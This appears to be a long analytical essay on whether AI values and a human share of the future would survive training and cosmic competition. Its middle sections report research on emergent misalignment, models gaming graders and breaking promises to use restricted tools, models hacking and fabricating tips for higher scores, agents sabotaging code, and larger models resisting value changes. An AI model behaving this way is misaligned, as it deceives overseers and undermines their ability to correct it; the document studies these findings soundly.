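In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have consistent preferences. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They had 23 models choose between pairs of these by answering only "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, so that always picking the first option would count as indifference.

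From the answers they estimated an average utility μ and a variance σ² for every outcome, chosen so that this formula predicted the model's choices as well as possible:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by the square root in the denominator, the model should pick the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time. No set of utilities would predict random answers well, but the predictions became more accurate as models grew larger. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of triples, while random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of them.

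An AI can have perfectly consistent values that are far from human ones, as a paperclip maximiser would. How a model ranks outcomes is more informative, and some of the rankings are unpleasant. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. But most of the larger models strongly disfavoured outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion. However, larger models were also more averse than smaller ones to having their preferences changed later, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct an AI's values after building it.

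The ten-to-one exchange rate between Japanese and American lives can come from a strong preference for one nationality or from a weak response to the number of lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model's utility for N lives in a country with the curve a ln N + b. If a is the same for both countries, one Japanese life equals N American lives when ln N is the difference between the two values of b, divided by a. When a is 1, a rate of ten to one requires a difference of about 2.3. When a is 0.1, so that utility rises much more slowly with the number of lives, a difference of 0.23 gives the same rate.

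The same curve is also somewhat encouraging, because its returns diminish, and diminishing returns made wrong proportions less harmful in the earlier example with two goods. An optimiser that maximised ln a + 0.1 ln b would spend about 9% of its budget on b and keep about 57% of the value, even if each good were worthless without the other. But so far the curve describes answers to a questionnaire, and this result is reassuring only if it also describes what a model would do with real resources.

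The format itself raises a more basic doubt, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't answer that two outcomes are equally good or refuse to rank lives by nationality. If it gives the same answer nearly every time, a slight bias towards one country's name looks the same as a firmly held value. GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly, and it isn't obvious whether that denial or its forced choices deserve more weight.

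Mazeika and colleagues checked their estimated utility rankings against answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-ranked option a little over 60% of the time. The rankings therefore partly predict answers outside the questionnaire, but they are wrong too often for us to treat them as a list of goals.

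Larger models have more similar preferences, even when different companies built them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this comes from overlapping training text. This finding helps Barnett most, and it suggests that AI values are drawn from a much narrower range than in Shah's toy model. But similarity between models doesn't show that their values are close to ours. The study's political comparison used politicians' views simulated by another language model, so it doesn't directly measure how far the models are from real people. All 23 models also date from before February 2025.

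Forced choices reveal little about the values a model expresses in ordinary use. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) identified values in real conversations and arranged them in a hierarchy. This avoids artificial dilemmas, but the user picks the subject and usually the purpose. A model that helps someone write a condolence letter will express compassion, and one that checks a tax return will express accuracy. A competent employee would do the same regardless of their own values. Users also almost never ask chatbots about decisions on the scale a powerful civilisation might face, such as what to do with a galaxy.

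### Narrow training with broad effects

If a model behaved well because it had stable values, a little training on one narrow subject shouldn't make it behave badly. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that the model then became immoral in general. It suggested that a bored user try random expired medicines, recommended theft and violence as ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In a follow-up, a model trained to use 19th-century names for birds began to express 19th-century opinions about women.

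An experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the effect. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on risky financial data. They then tried to repair the model by *steering*, which means altering its internal activity as it writes. They used two variants of the method to push that activity in a direction that had corresponded to honesty in the original model.

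| Version of the model | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment score | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After training on risky financial data | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Same, steered (first variant) | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Same, steered (second variant) | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Steering made the damaged model more honest than the original, but removed only about half of the misaligned answers. The original model's direction for honesty still worked, so the training seems to have changed how the model used the concept without destroying it.

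The damage also varies from question to question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity while reading a question, recorded before the narrow training, helped predict how badly the model would answer that question afterwards. Some of what looks like a new character may therefore be a tendency the model already had.

Models can pick up such behaviour even when nobody chooses bad examples. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks the company really used. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes the researchers' report that as soon as the model learned to cheat, it also began considering malicious goals, cooperating with bad actors and sabotaging research. Safety training with chat-style prompts then restored good behaviour in chat, but the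 model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the other bad behaviour, although the model still cheated.

On the fragility view, it is worrying that so little training can change a model's behaviour. One narrow lesson, or even the way a prompt describes that lesson, can determine whether the same model behaves decently. The direction of the change gives some support to the hopeful view. These models became bad in ways people recognise rather than acquiring inhuman aims, which suggests that they had learned something like the human distinction between good and bad and that training could make them better or worse as a whole. According to Astral Codex Ten, several people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, speculated that this was very good news. If a few bad examples can make a model bad in general, a few good ones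 might make it good in general, and nobody would have to teach it each human value separately.

That counts against the idea that developers must specify every detail of human morality. But an AI that understands our values and inverts them would, like the worst of Soares's aliens, be a worse successor than a paperclip maximiser. The experiments make it less likely that models will lack human concepts, but it remains uncertain whether models will keep using those concepts as we would wish.

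### Pleasing the grader

Much of the training that makes models capable is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The developers hope the model will learn to do the task, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and aim at that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

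Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model cares more about its grader or its users. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents say the grader prefers, the model cares more about the grader than about the users. To check the method, they first trained models to please one particular party. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model served.

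They then applied it to several saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users against the developers instead, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the shift was mostly specific to the grader.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Before it had seen any of the documents, the late version broke its promise close to 87% of the time. The late version could evidently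 keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed would earn a reward.

These were unfinished versions, and the results cover only coding tasks and a few related tests of honesty. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general, since both copies of the early version broke fewer promises than before. Training models to cheat raised one measure of siding with the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports a much smaller rise in another model, Kimi K2.5.

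The pattern may also not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, a well-documented open model, using versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. This was one project on a training course, and Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for it to refute the original result, but it counts against assuming that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

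There is evidence of the same motive outside the laboratory. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that AI models have recently hacked a large company, meddled with government data and sent police a fabricated tip about a homicide, all to improve their scores on tests. This behaviour fits neither Barnett's picture of AI as a docile employee nor the opposing picture of an AI trying to remake the universe.

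An AI's desire for high scores might even be useful to people. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AIs, argues in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* that motives of this kind may take very few resources to satisfy, so developers could gain an AI's cooperation by rewarding it for behaving safely. That would help people keep their share of the future, but it wouldn't make the AI a good successor, because a desire for high scores gives no guidance on how to use a galaxy's resources once nobody is scoring the AI.

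### How training spreads a trait

Biologists have studied a similar problem for a long time, because natural selection also changes traits that it doesn't select for directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that reinforcement learning follows a version of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

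Here z measures how much of the trait an answer shows, and w is how strongly training favours that answer. The covariance is positive if favoured answers tend to show more of the trait. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and 60% of the flattering answers succeed, compared with 50% of the others. If training favours answers in proportion to their success, flattery rises from 50% to about 54.5% in one round. After ten rounds it reaches 86%, although nobody intended to reward it. The equation closely matched the changes that Soubki and colleagues observed in tests on language models.

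The equation also bears on Christiano's hope that a trillionth of an AI's preferences might be kind. If kindness is unrelated to reward, such selection neither favours nor disfavours it, and a small amount could survive. But suppose kindness slightly reduces reward, so that each round lowers the odds of a kind answer by 1%. After a thousand rounds, the odds would be about 1/23,000 of their original value. This supports Christiano's own worry about long training, even if the disadvantage is small. However, the equation describes how often a behaviour occurs, and a motive might survive without affecting behaviour during training.

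How common a behaviour is before training also affects how common it becomes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar equation that combines a behaviour's initial frequency with its advantage in reward. With one constant fitted to a single training run, the equation's predicted gains in reward across 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Measurements from before reinforcement learning began could also be used to predict whether a given reward would increase or suppress a type of misbehaviour. For example, if training multiplied a behaviour's odds by 150, a behaviour that began in 1% of answers would end in about 60%, while one that began in 0.01% would end in about 1.5%.

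This gives some support to Barnett's view, because models begin with habits learned from people. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates the same point for cases where several behaviours earn equal reward and training amplifies whichever was already more common. A model that starts out decent could stay decent as long as decent behaviour earns as much reward as the alternatives.

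Other work identifies a pressure in the opposite direction. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, sets out a formal method for separating the pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, such as seeking reward. If a model practises 10,000 times across 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind has about 100 chances to grow stronger, while a habit of aiming for whatever the grader rewards has all 10,000. In the simpler mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough. Developers want AIs that can do many different things, so the training that makes them more capable may also push their values away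 from their human starting point, which is more worrying than a bad result from any single test.

The people who design a model's training don't always know what they are passing on to it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's traits can reach a model through the judge's scores alone. In one set of runs, this happened even though the model's answers consisted of numbers and its overall behaviour changed very little.

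### Values under more power and reflection

No experiment so far has studied a model that has both the power to do as it likes and the time to work out what that is. The closest is a toy experiment. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) had a very small model score its own answers, mostly to questions about itself and about moral dilemmas, and trained it on those scores. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but one ended up professing love for the universe, another became a party loyalist, another wrote hyphenated nonsense, and another gave itself full marks for saying that its answer was complete.

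These runs imitate reflection poorly, since the model gave itself a number from 0 to 9 and never had to defend it. They do show how far identical starting points can drift apart when nothing outside corrects them. Carlsmith doubted that small differences between people usually grow on reflection, and a person's reasoning is much better anchored than the model's was here. It is unknown whether a capable AI's reasoning would also be better anchored.

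Redwood Research describes another way an AI's values could change in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. Once deployed, an AI that wants only reward or continued use may stop finding those aims relevant and begin to reflect on what else to pursue. If one copy adopts an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance, it could pass the goal to other copies through shared memory. A measurement of the AI's values that was accurate at release could then be wrong a month later. The argument doesn't establish how likely such a change is.

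Current models do behave badly in settings more realistic than a questionnaire. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while working as agents. The motive for coaching whistleblowers looks more human than alien, even if the developers didn't want the behaviour. But motives that look human in an office may still lead to something we'd hate on the scale of a galaxy. Carlsmith makes this point about an AI whose idea of honesty or helpfulness is slightly off.

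Researchers can partly get around the limits of behavioural tests by looking inside a model. According to Booth, the company Goodfire trained models on mathematical puzzles, gave them a file of answers and told them not to open it. With ordinary training, the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire then used a detector for internal signs of cheating and lowered the reward when it detected them, which sharply reduced the cheating. Goodfire has so far tested this only on models about a three-hundredth the size of the largest ones, and a detector finds only concepts that researchers already know how to look for.

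It may be too early to ask what a model's values are. Betley (2026) argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that the usual vocabulary for describing models is probably inadequate, and proposes describing cognitive patterns, the separate computations that influence a model's actions in different contexts. A model that is kind in conversation and ruthless in a graded test would then have two such patterns, and there might not yet be a fact about which one reflects its real values. Christiano and Soares both predict what such a system would want after resolving this conflict, but present methods can measure only the competing patterns that exist before then.

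## Whether a small share would survive competition and change

Even if the first powerful AIs treat people well, their successors may have to compete for a very long time with rivals that care only about growing. A share of the universe that humans inherit, buy or are given helps only if it lasts. Its owners could lose it to faster-growing neighbours, or keep it but come to want something else.

### Selection at the frontier

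The pessimistic case starts with an economic model by Hanson (1998), who worked out in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* what settlers would be like at the edge of an expanding civilisation. He assumed that settlers want different things, that each colony decides for itself, and that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, so whoever arrives first keeps them. In his model, each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", ships that can found new colonies.

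Let N be the number of seeds a colony can produce, and A the number that must set out for one to arrive. The colony then has N/A successful offspring on average. If N/A were above 1 at the frontier, some colony could launch slightly sooner, with fewer seeds, and still replace itself. Its descendants would become the new frontier. This continues until N/A is exactly 1. If only one seed in a million survives the journey, a frontier colony uses all its resources to make a million seeds, one of which takes root. Settlers who would rather stay and enjoy their star fall behind the frontier.

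Colonists who accidentally fall behind would still share their ancestors' preferences, so they would use up whatever grows quickly and hurry after the others. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched".

Resources that the first settlers leave unused could be worth a great deal to another civilisation. In Hanson's model, the first settlers may ignore most starlight and most of the mass of stars, because large engineering projects take too long to pay off. A slower and more patient civilisation could follow and use them. Even at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half the volume. Hanson says that leaving out slower waves with different preferences is perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis, which he wrote mainly to explain why we see no aliens. He also left out coordination between colonies. In *Rapacious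 Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

### Growth without enjoyment

Nick Bostrom's 2004 paper on the future of human evolution applies the same worry to life behind the frontier. If people can run as software and replace parts of their minds with standard modules that work better, competition might favour minds that replace nearly everything, including whatever made them conscious. Or minds might stay conscious but give up humour, love, art and idle conversation because these give them no competitive advantage. Either way, the civilisation could be immensely productive while nobody in it enjoyed anything. In the model's terms, R would be huge, and s and q would both be close to zero. Bostrom thought avoiding this might require a single global authority able to control the direction of evolution.

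In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that with enough further selection, our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will directly want more descendants of their own. Selection has given humans a muddle of habits and desires that led to descendants in the past. He argues that knowing one wants more descendants, and working out how to get them, would be more effective in varied and changing environments. He calls this prediction one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

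Hanson thinks changing the political system wouldn't help much. Under a world government that decided who could reproduce, selection would favour whoever was best at winning its approval. Altruism can also defeat itself. If someone builds a useful bridge by sacrificing whatever made them public-spirited, such as their family or culture, the future will have fewer people who build bridges. The only solution Hanson sees is for a strong government of the whole civilisation to stop evolution, but he thinks the resulting risk of rot is too great.

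He allows for several possible equilibria, including some in which maximising descendants also serves other values. But the main weakness of the prediction is that selection acts on behaviour. A being that wants to fill the galaxy with art, and understands that it must first survive and multiply, may behave just like one that only wants to multiply. Selection can't favour one over the other until the first starts making art instead of multiplying.

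### Expanding first and enjoying later

Carl Shulman based a reply on this point in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for many people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Locusts seem bound to win because they devote no resources to happiness.

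But the Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly full speed, and wait to create happy lives until little is left to claim. Until then, they differ from the Locusts only in carrying an instruction about what to do later. Each probe already needs an AI, star maps and a huge library of technical knowledge. Shulman estimated that the instruction might add a billionth to this data, and that the data would be a small part of the probe's mass. He concluded that the instruction might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, or less than four days at close to the speed of light.

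In an infinite universe, even a tiny speed disadvantage would eventually be fatal to the Eudaimonians, because the Locusts would get around them and enclose them. If the two start a distance d apart and one is slower by a fraction ε, the slower side ends up inside a sphere about d/ε across. With d at 10 light years and ε at one trillionth, the sphere would be 10 trillion light years across. On Ord's figures, the region anyone can reach has a radius of only 16.5 billion light years, so the Locusts could not finish enclosing the Eudaimonians.

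The next table applies this geometry to other speed penalties. It assumes that both sides start together, spread evenly and keep whatever they reach first.

| Eudaimonians' speed penalty | Their part of the reachable universe |
|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 49.9% |
| One part in 10 billion | 44% |
| One part in a billion | 3% |
| One part in a million | About half a galaxy |

The result is therefore less secure than "one part in a trillion" suggests. A penalty of one in a billion would leave the Eudaimonians with almost nothing. They would do better if the rivals started further apart. With 10 million light years between them, the Eudaimonians would still get 49.9% under a penalty of one in a million. Shulman also expected random differences, such as the spacing of stars and collisions with meteorites, to outweigh such tiny disadvantages.

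Mutation is the other obvious danger, since a line of probes that lost the instruction would turn into Locusts. Shulman pointed out that computers can compare spare copies and correct errors, which animals can't do with their genes. If each copy of some part of the instruction independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a probe that keeps three copies and follows the majority has about a three-in-a-trillion chance of getting that part wrong. More copies would reduce the chance further.

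The number of generations also matters. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers travel short distances, so they pass through many generations and selection has many chances to act. There are few generations if probes fly straight to distant galaxies, but competition might still change the strategies of settlers who had to optimise for speed.

The Eudaimonians also would not have to burn all their resources as they expand. Wasteful ways to gain speed, such as dismantling a solar system to build one huge rocket, make sense only while there is plenty left to claim. As the universe fills up, they gain less from such projects, and they have no reason to burn the last stars they settle.

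Hanson largely accepted the argument in a comment, but said it depended on a lot of foresight and self-control, and on controlling a large fraction of the frontier at the start. The reply was that patience is easier to program into a probe than to find in a human.

Another commenter worried that unless a star is easy to defend, the Eudaimonians might have to spend all its resources on weapons to keep it. Shulman thought the great distances between stars would help. An attack might ruin a plan to use a star's energy slowly over trillions of years, but the owners could still use it quickly. Using it quickly would waste part of the share, because computation takes less energy as the universe cools.

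The same commenter feared that the probes might suffer. A probe that ran out of energy might feel something like starvation, and in a large enough fleet this could outweigh the happiness created later. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, so even very unhappy control programs wouldn't change the total much. The commenter came to think they had been somewhat too pessimistic. They also asked why anyone would pay for happiness in other galaxies. Shulman answered that an enormous launch needs public support, and nobody would support a plan for Locusts.

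### When successors need redesigning

Shulman's probes copy a finished design, but a later forum essay on whether values will stop affecting success in competition considers competitors that must keep inventing better minds. An AI that insists on successors with exactly its own values has to check every new design. A rival willing to give any successor power can take more risks and may improve faster.

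The essay compares this with countries whose colonies broke away. Some of those colonies became extremely influential and kept part of the parent country's culture, but a country that demanded perfect loyalty might never have founded them. Today's most powerful societies are also not the ones that try hardest to stop their members' values from changing. Competition may therefore favour successors that resemble their makers a good deal but not perfectly.

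This could be a far greater burden than an extra file on a probe, because it recurs with every redesign. If checking leaves a lineage 1% smaller after each redesign than it would otherwise be, the lineage will be 37% of the size it could have been after 100 redesigns, and 0.004% after 1,000. Whether the Eudaimonians keep up then depends on how much technology remains to be invented when the race begins. If technology is nearly complete by the time the probes leave, they can copy one well-tested design. If not, the essay suggests that competition will make exact values hardest to preserve near new frontiers, whether these are empty regions of space or new kinds of mind.

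The essay gives this kind of continuing competition at least a 30% chance. One benefit is that a paperclip maximiser would have just as much trouble preserving its goal. The essay's guess is that the resulting civilisations would resemble those of an unknown alien species and be worth about 10% as much as a future that humans controlled. That is far above Yudkowsky's estimate, though the 10% figure is based only on intuition.

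### Patience and altruism

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) went further than Shulman and argued that competition might help people with good values. He compared two reasons for optimism. The first is that self-interested people bargain with each other and build a world that is good to live in. The second is that altruistic people gain influence and use it to make the world good.

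Christiano thought that the many people who expect evolution to remove altruism confuse what evolution did to animals with what selection does to beings that plan. Animals don't reason backwards from distant goals, so evolution had to give them immediate desires for food, safety and sex. Humans can plan but can't pass on their plans reliably, because each child forms new values. A charitable foundation has the same problem, because each new employee pulls it back towards the values of the people it can hire. Beings that could plan and choose their successors' values would have neither limitation. Any of them who cared about the distant future, for whatever reason, would want to survive and gather resources.

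Christiano concluded that selection favours patience. Suppose a patient group's wealth grows by 4% a year, while everyone else spends more and grows theirs by 3%. If the patient group starts with 1% of all wealth, it will own half after about 475 years and more than 99% after a thousand. Preferences about one's own comfort would gradually lose influence to preferences about how society will look in the long run.

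He expected those long-run preferences to be fairly good, because people tend to reason in more public-spirited ways about the far future and few want most of civilisation's resources for themselves. If people bargained successfully, he thought the result would be perhaps ten times worse than what his own values recommended, but probably not a thousand times worse. Like Greenblatt, he suspected that deliberate altruists would produce most of the value, even if they controlled only 1% of the resources.

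One commenter pointed out that all this assumes somebody builds AIs with stable values soon, while people still have altruistic values to give them, and that such AIs can compete with messier designs. Christiano agreed that he hadn't addressed the transition. He put the probability that humanity would manage it between 50% and 90%.

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) divides the argument into three premises and disputes each one: that people who care most about the future will have the most influence over it, that their values are close to Christiano's, and that a future shaped by such people will be good.

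Crawford's best objection is that fanatics care about the future too. He models the spread of values with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the fraction of the population in group i, fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate. A group's share grows whenever it spreads faster than average. If altruists start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else spreads at 1, they make up about 60% of the population after ten periods. If 0.2% of the population starts out as fanatics who spread at 1.8, the altruists rise to about 20% after eight periods and then decline. By the twentieth period they are back near 1%, and fanatics make up almost all the rest.

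These rates are invented, and Crawford thinks it implausible that either group would stay ahead indefinitely. Careful altruism may appeal to people in good times, while movements such as Nazism and Maoism spread quickly in times of fear. Altruists may reason better and cooperate more easily, but fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence opponents. The argument from patience gives a good reason to expect long-term values to win, but a much weaker reason to expect those values to be good, because a fanatic can be just as patient as an altruist.

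Crawford also doubts that people who care about the future will outdo those who don't. Those who care have more reason to hesitate before acting drastically, because they see more at stake, know how hard the consequences are to predict, and aren't sure what they would want after reflection. Someone with short-term aims can change the distant future without meaning to. This objection is less persuasive, because a cautious group can put off irreversible decisions and still save its money. The objection matters mainly if somebody else makes an irreversible decision first.

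Even complete control by altruists might not secure a good future, because they could fail to give their AIs the values they intended, give them values they later regretted, or run into hostile aliens. Crawford concludes that we should be deeply uncertain whether the future will be good. This is a reasonable response to Christiano's confidence, but it does not settle how large the danger is.

The replicator equation also assumes that competition never ends. A group that always grows more slowly than the average eventually loses its whole share, however small the difference. It can keep a share only if something stops the competition, such as secure property.

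### Losing influence without a takeover

The Eudaimonians begin with a fleet as good as their rivals'. A civilisation in that position may have to give up very little to keep its values, but people today don't yet own any probes and may have trouble getting them. Someone could work out how to preserve instructions for a billion years and still have no probes to send.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose influence even if no AI rebelled. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today largely because they need people. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of the economy's output and consumer spending about 70%. States need taxpayers, soldiers and willing officials. If AIs can do this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge will lose to companies that don't, and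 a government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to voters.

The losses also reinforce one another. People might try to protect their incomes through politics, but the companies that profit from automation could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Aligning each AI with its developer's intentions wouldn't prevent this, because an AI can faithfully serve a company that no longer depends on human workers or customers.

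Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die with them, which limited how harmful ideologies could become. If AIs can create, spread and consume ideas by themselves, that limit disappears. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early example. Users' accounts of Sydney entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

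They distinguish between *relative* disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, and *absolute* disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment can look like the small share that satisfies someone with modest values. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

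But relative disempowerment can become absolute. If the economy grows by 10% a year and human incomes grow by 3%, people are 19 times richer after a century, but their share of total income has fallen to 0.14% of what it was. They can live very comfortably as long as they want things that are cheap to make. But if the price of land rises as fast as the economy grows, they can afford only 0.14% as much land as before. The same could happen with energy and raw materials, so even a growing income doesn't guarantee that people can buy what they need to live.

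Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out resistance, the feedback that might stop it. People respond to what they believe is coming, as when customers rush to withdraw their money from a bank they expect to fail. Fear of AI could therefore cause political conflict, reversals and sudden changes of direction well before AI can replace everyone. Jedlička calls such a rupture a *social singularity*. He draws on the history of weapons to argue that people still decide whether to use what a new technology makes possible.

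He is right that a smooth decline without opposition is unlikely, and different countries may well respond differently. But resistance has usually relied on strikes, taxes, votes and soldiers who refuse to fire, and most of these work because the powerful need ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the decline and coordinate against it, and answer that AI weakens these means of resistance. Resistance is therefore much more promising early on. People who think AI will soon do their job also have less reason to train for it, which can speed up the decline.

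### Whether early arrangements can last

If people secure a share, they will want rules that protect it. The longest-lived institutions so far have lasted only a few thousand years. But in *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything human minds can, would make it possible to keep an institution faithful to almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say much less about how likely this is.

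Storing the goals is easy, since error correction works for a constitution as well as for a probe. Stopping AIs from changing their minds as they learn is harder. The institution could keep an original copy of an AI that judged cases by the founding values, and restart it whenever a difficult question arose. It could brief several copies differently and let them argue, or take a majority vote. If some line of thought reliably changed the AIs' values, the institution could ban it, even if that meant ending philosophical inquiry.

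A commenter described a way this could still fail. Suppose a civilisation wants as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AIs finds an argument that a new design would produce pleasure twice as efficiently. If the argument is wrong but a flaw in how all the AIs reason makes them accept it, they will unanimously adopt a design that produces something else, even though no stored copy has drifted and every vote is honest. The same flaw could ruin a small share that its owners had protected perfectly from outsiders.

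In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that lasting arrangements are fairly likely to begin within our lifetimes. In the past, leaders died and couldn't choose their successors' values. Advanced technology could let leaders live indefinitely, design citizens who approve of them, or alter their own minds so that their views never change. Two countries could also build AIs to enforce a treaty that neither could later break. MacAskill expects this century to settle about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

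A regime that can initially secure power for only a short time could still last indefinitely. MacAskill imagines leaders who can hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Ten such steps would take them past 10,000 years. But if each step had a 5% chance of failing, the chance of completing all ten would be about 60%. To last indefinitely, the regime would have to keep reducing the risk of failure, which is plausible if it controls the technology that could threaten it but much less so if it has capable rivals.

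In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that any of this would last forever, because even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilisation would have to compete with expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. That is long enough for most human purposes. The limit would matter more to someone with linear values, because most of what a civilisation could do with a galaxy may come later.

The outcome of such a meeting would depend partly on whether it is easier to defend a star system than to conquer one. If defence is much easier, even a weak owner could keep a few stars for as long as they were useful. The Eudaimonians would then not have to spend everything on weapons, as the commenter feared, and the competition that drives the replicator equation would stop. Nobody knows whether defence would be that much easier, and the advantage that castles and trenches once gave defenders ended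 when somebody invented a way past them.

Strong defences would protect the distribution of stars that existed when settlement began, however unfair. Forethought's essay estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output might be enough to send small probes to every star in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach, so the stars could be divided up soon after AI begins to speed up technology. If the first to arrive kept each star, the best-equipped groups would get nearly all of them. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and people who had already lost their economic influence would have little to bid with. They could get stars later only if an owner chose to give or trade them.

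## Whether to accept worse values for earlier or larger growth

If whoever reaches a star first can keep it, a civilisation has a reason to hurry, even if hurrying means settling for values it likes less. But accepting worse values makes sense only if nobody could get the same capacity later with better values. That depends on how much would be lost by waiting, and by whom.

### What delay costs

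In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom made the best-known estimate of how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, and that each could support ten billion biological people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes more than ten trillion lives. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

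Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should take priority, even though this argument seems to favour speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. For a standard utilitarian, he writes, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The expansion of the universe supports a similar conclusion. On Ord's figures, the region we can affect loses about one part in 5.5 billion of its volume each year. A century's delay would shrink the region by about two parts in 100 million, and a 1% loss would take about 55 million years.

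Bostrom argues for putting safety before speed, and his argument covers more than extinction. He counts as an existential risk anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of life from Earth, and a permanent change to much worse values could do that. His argument therefore also weighs against accepting such a change in exchange for faster growth. It assumes that value keeps adding up across people and that later lives count about as much as earlier ones, although he thinks a weaker version of either assumption would be enough.

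### Arriving sooner and doing better for good

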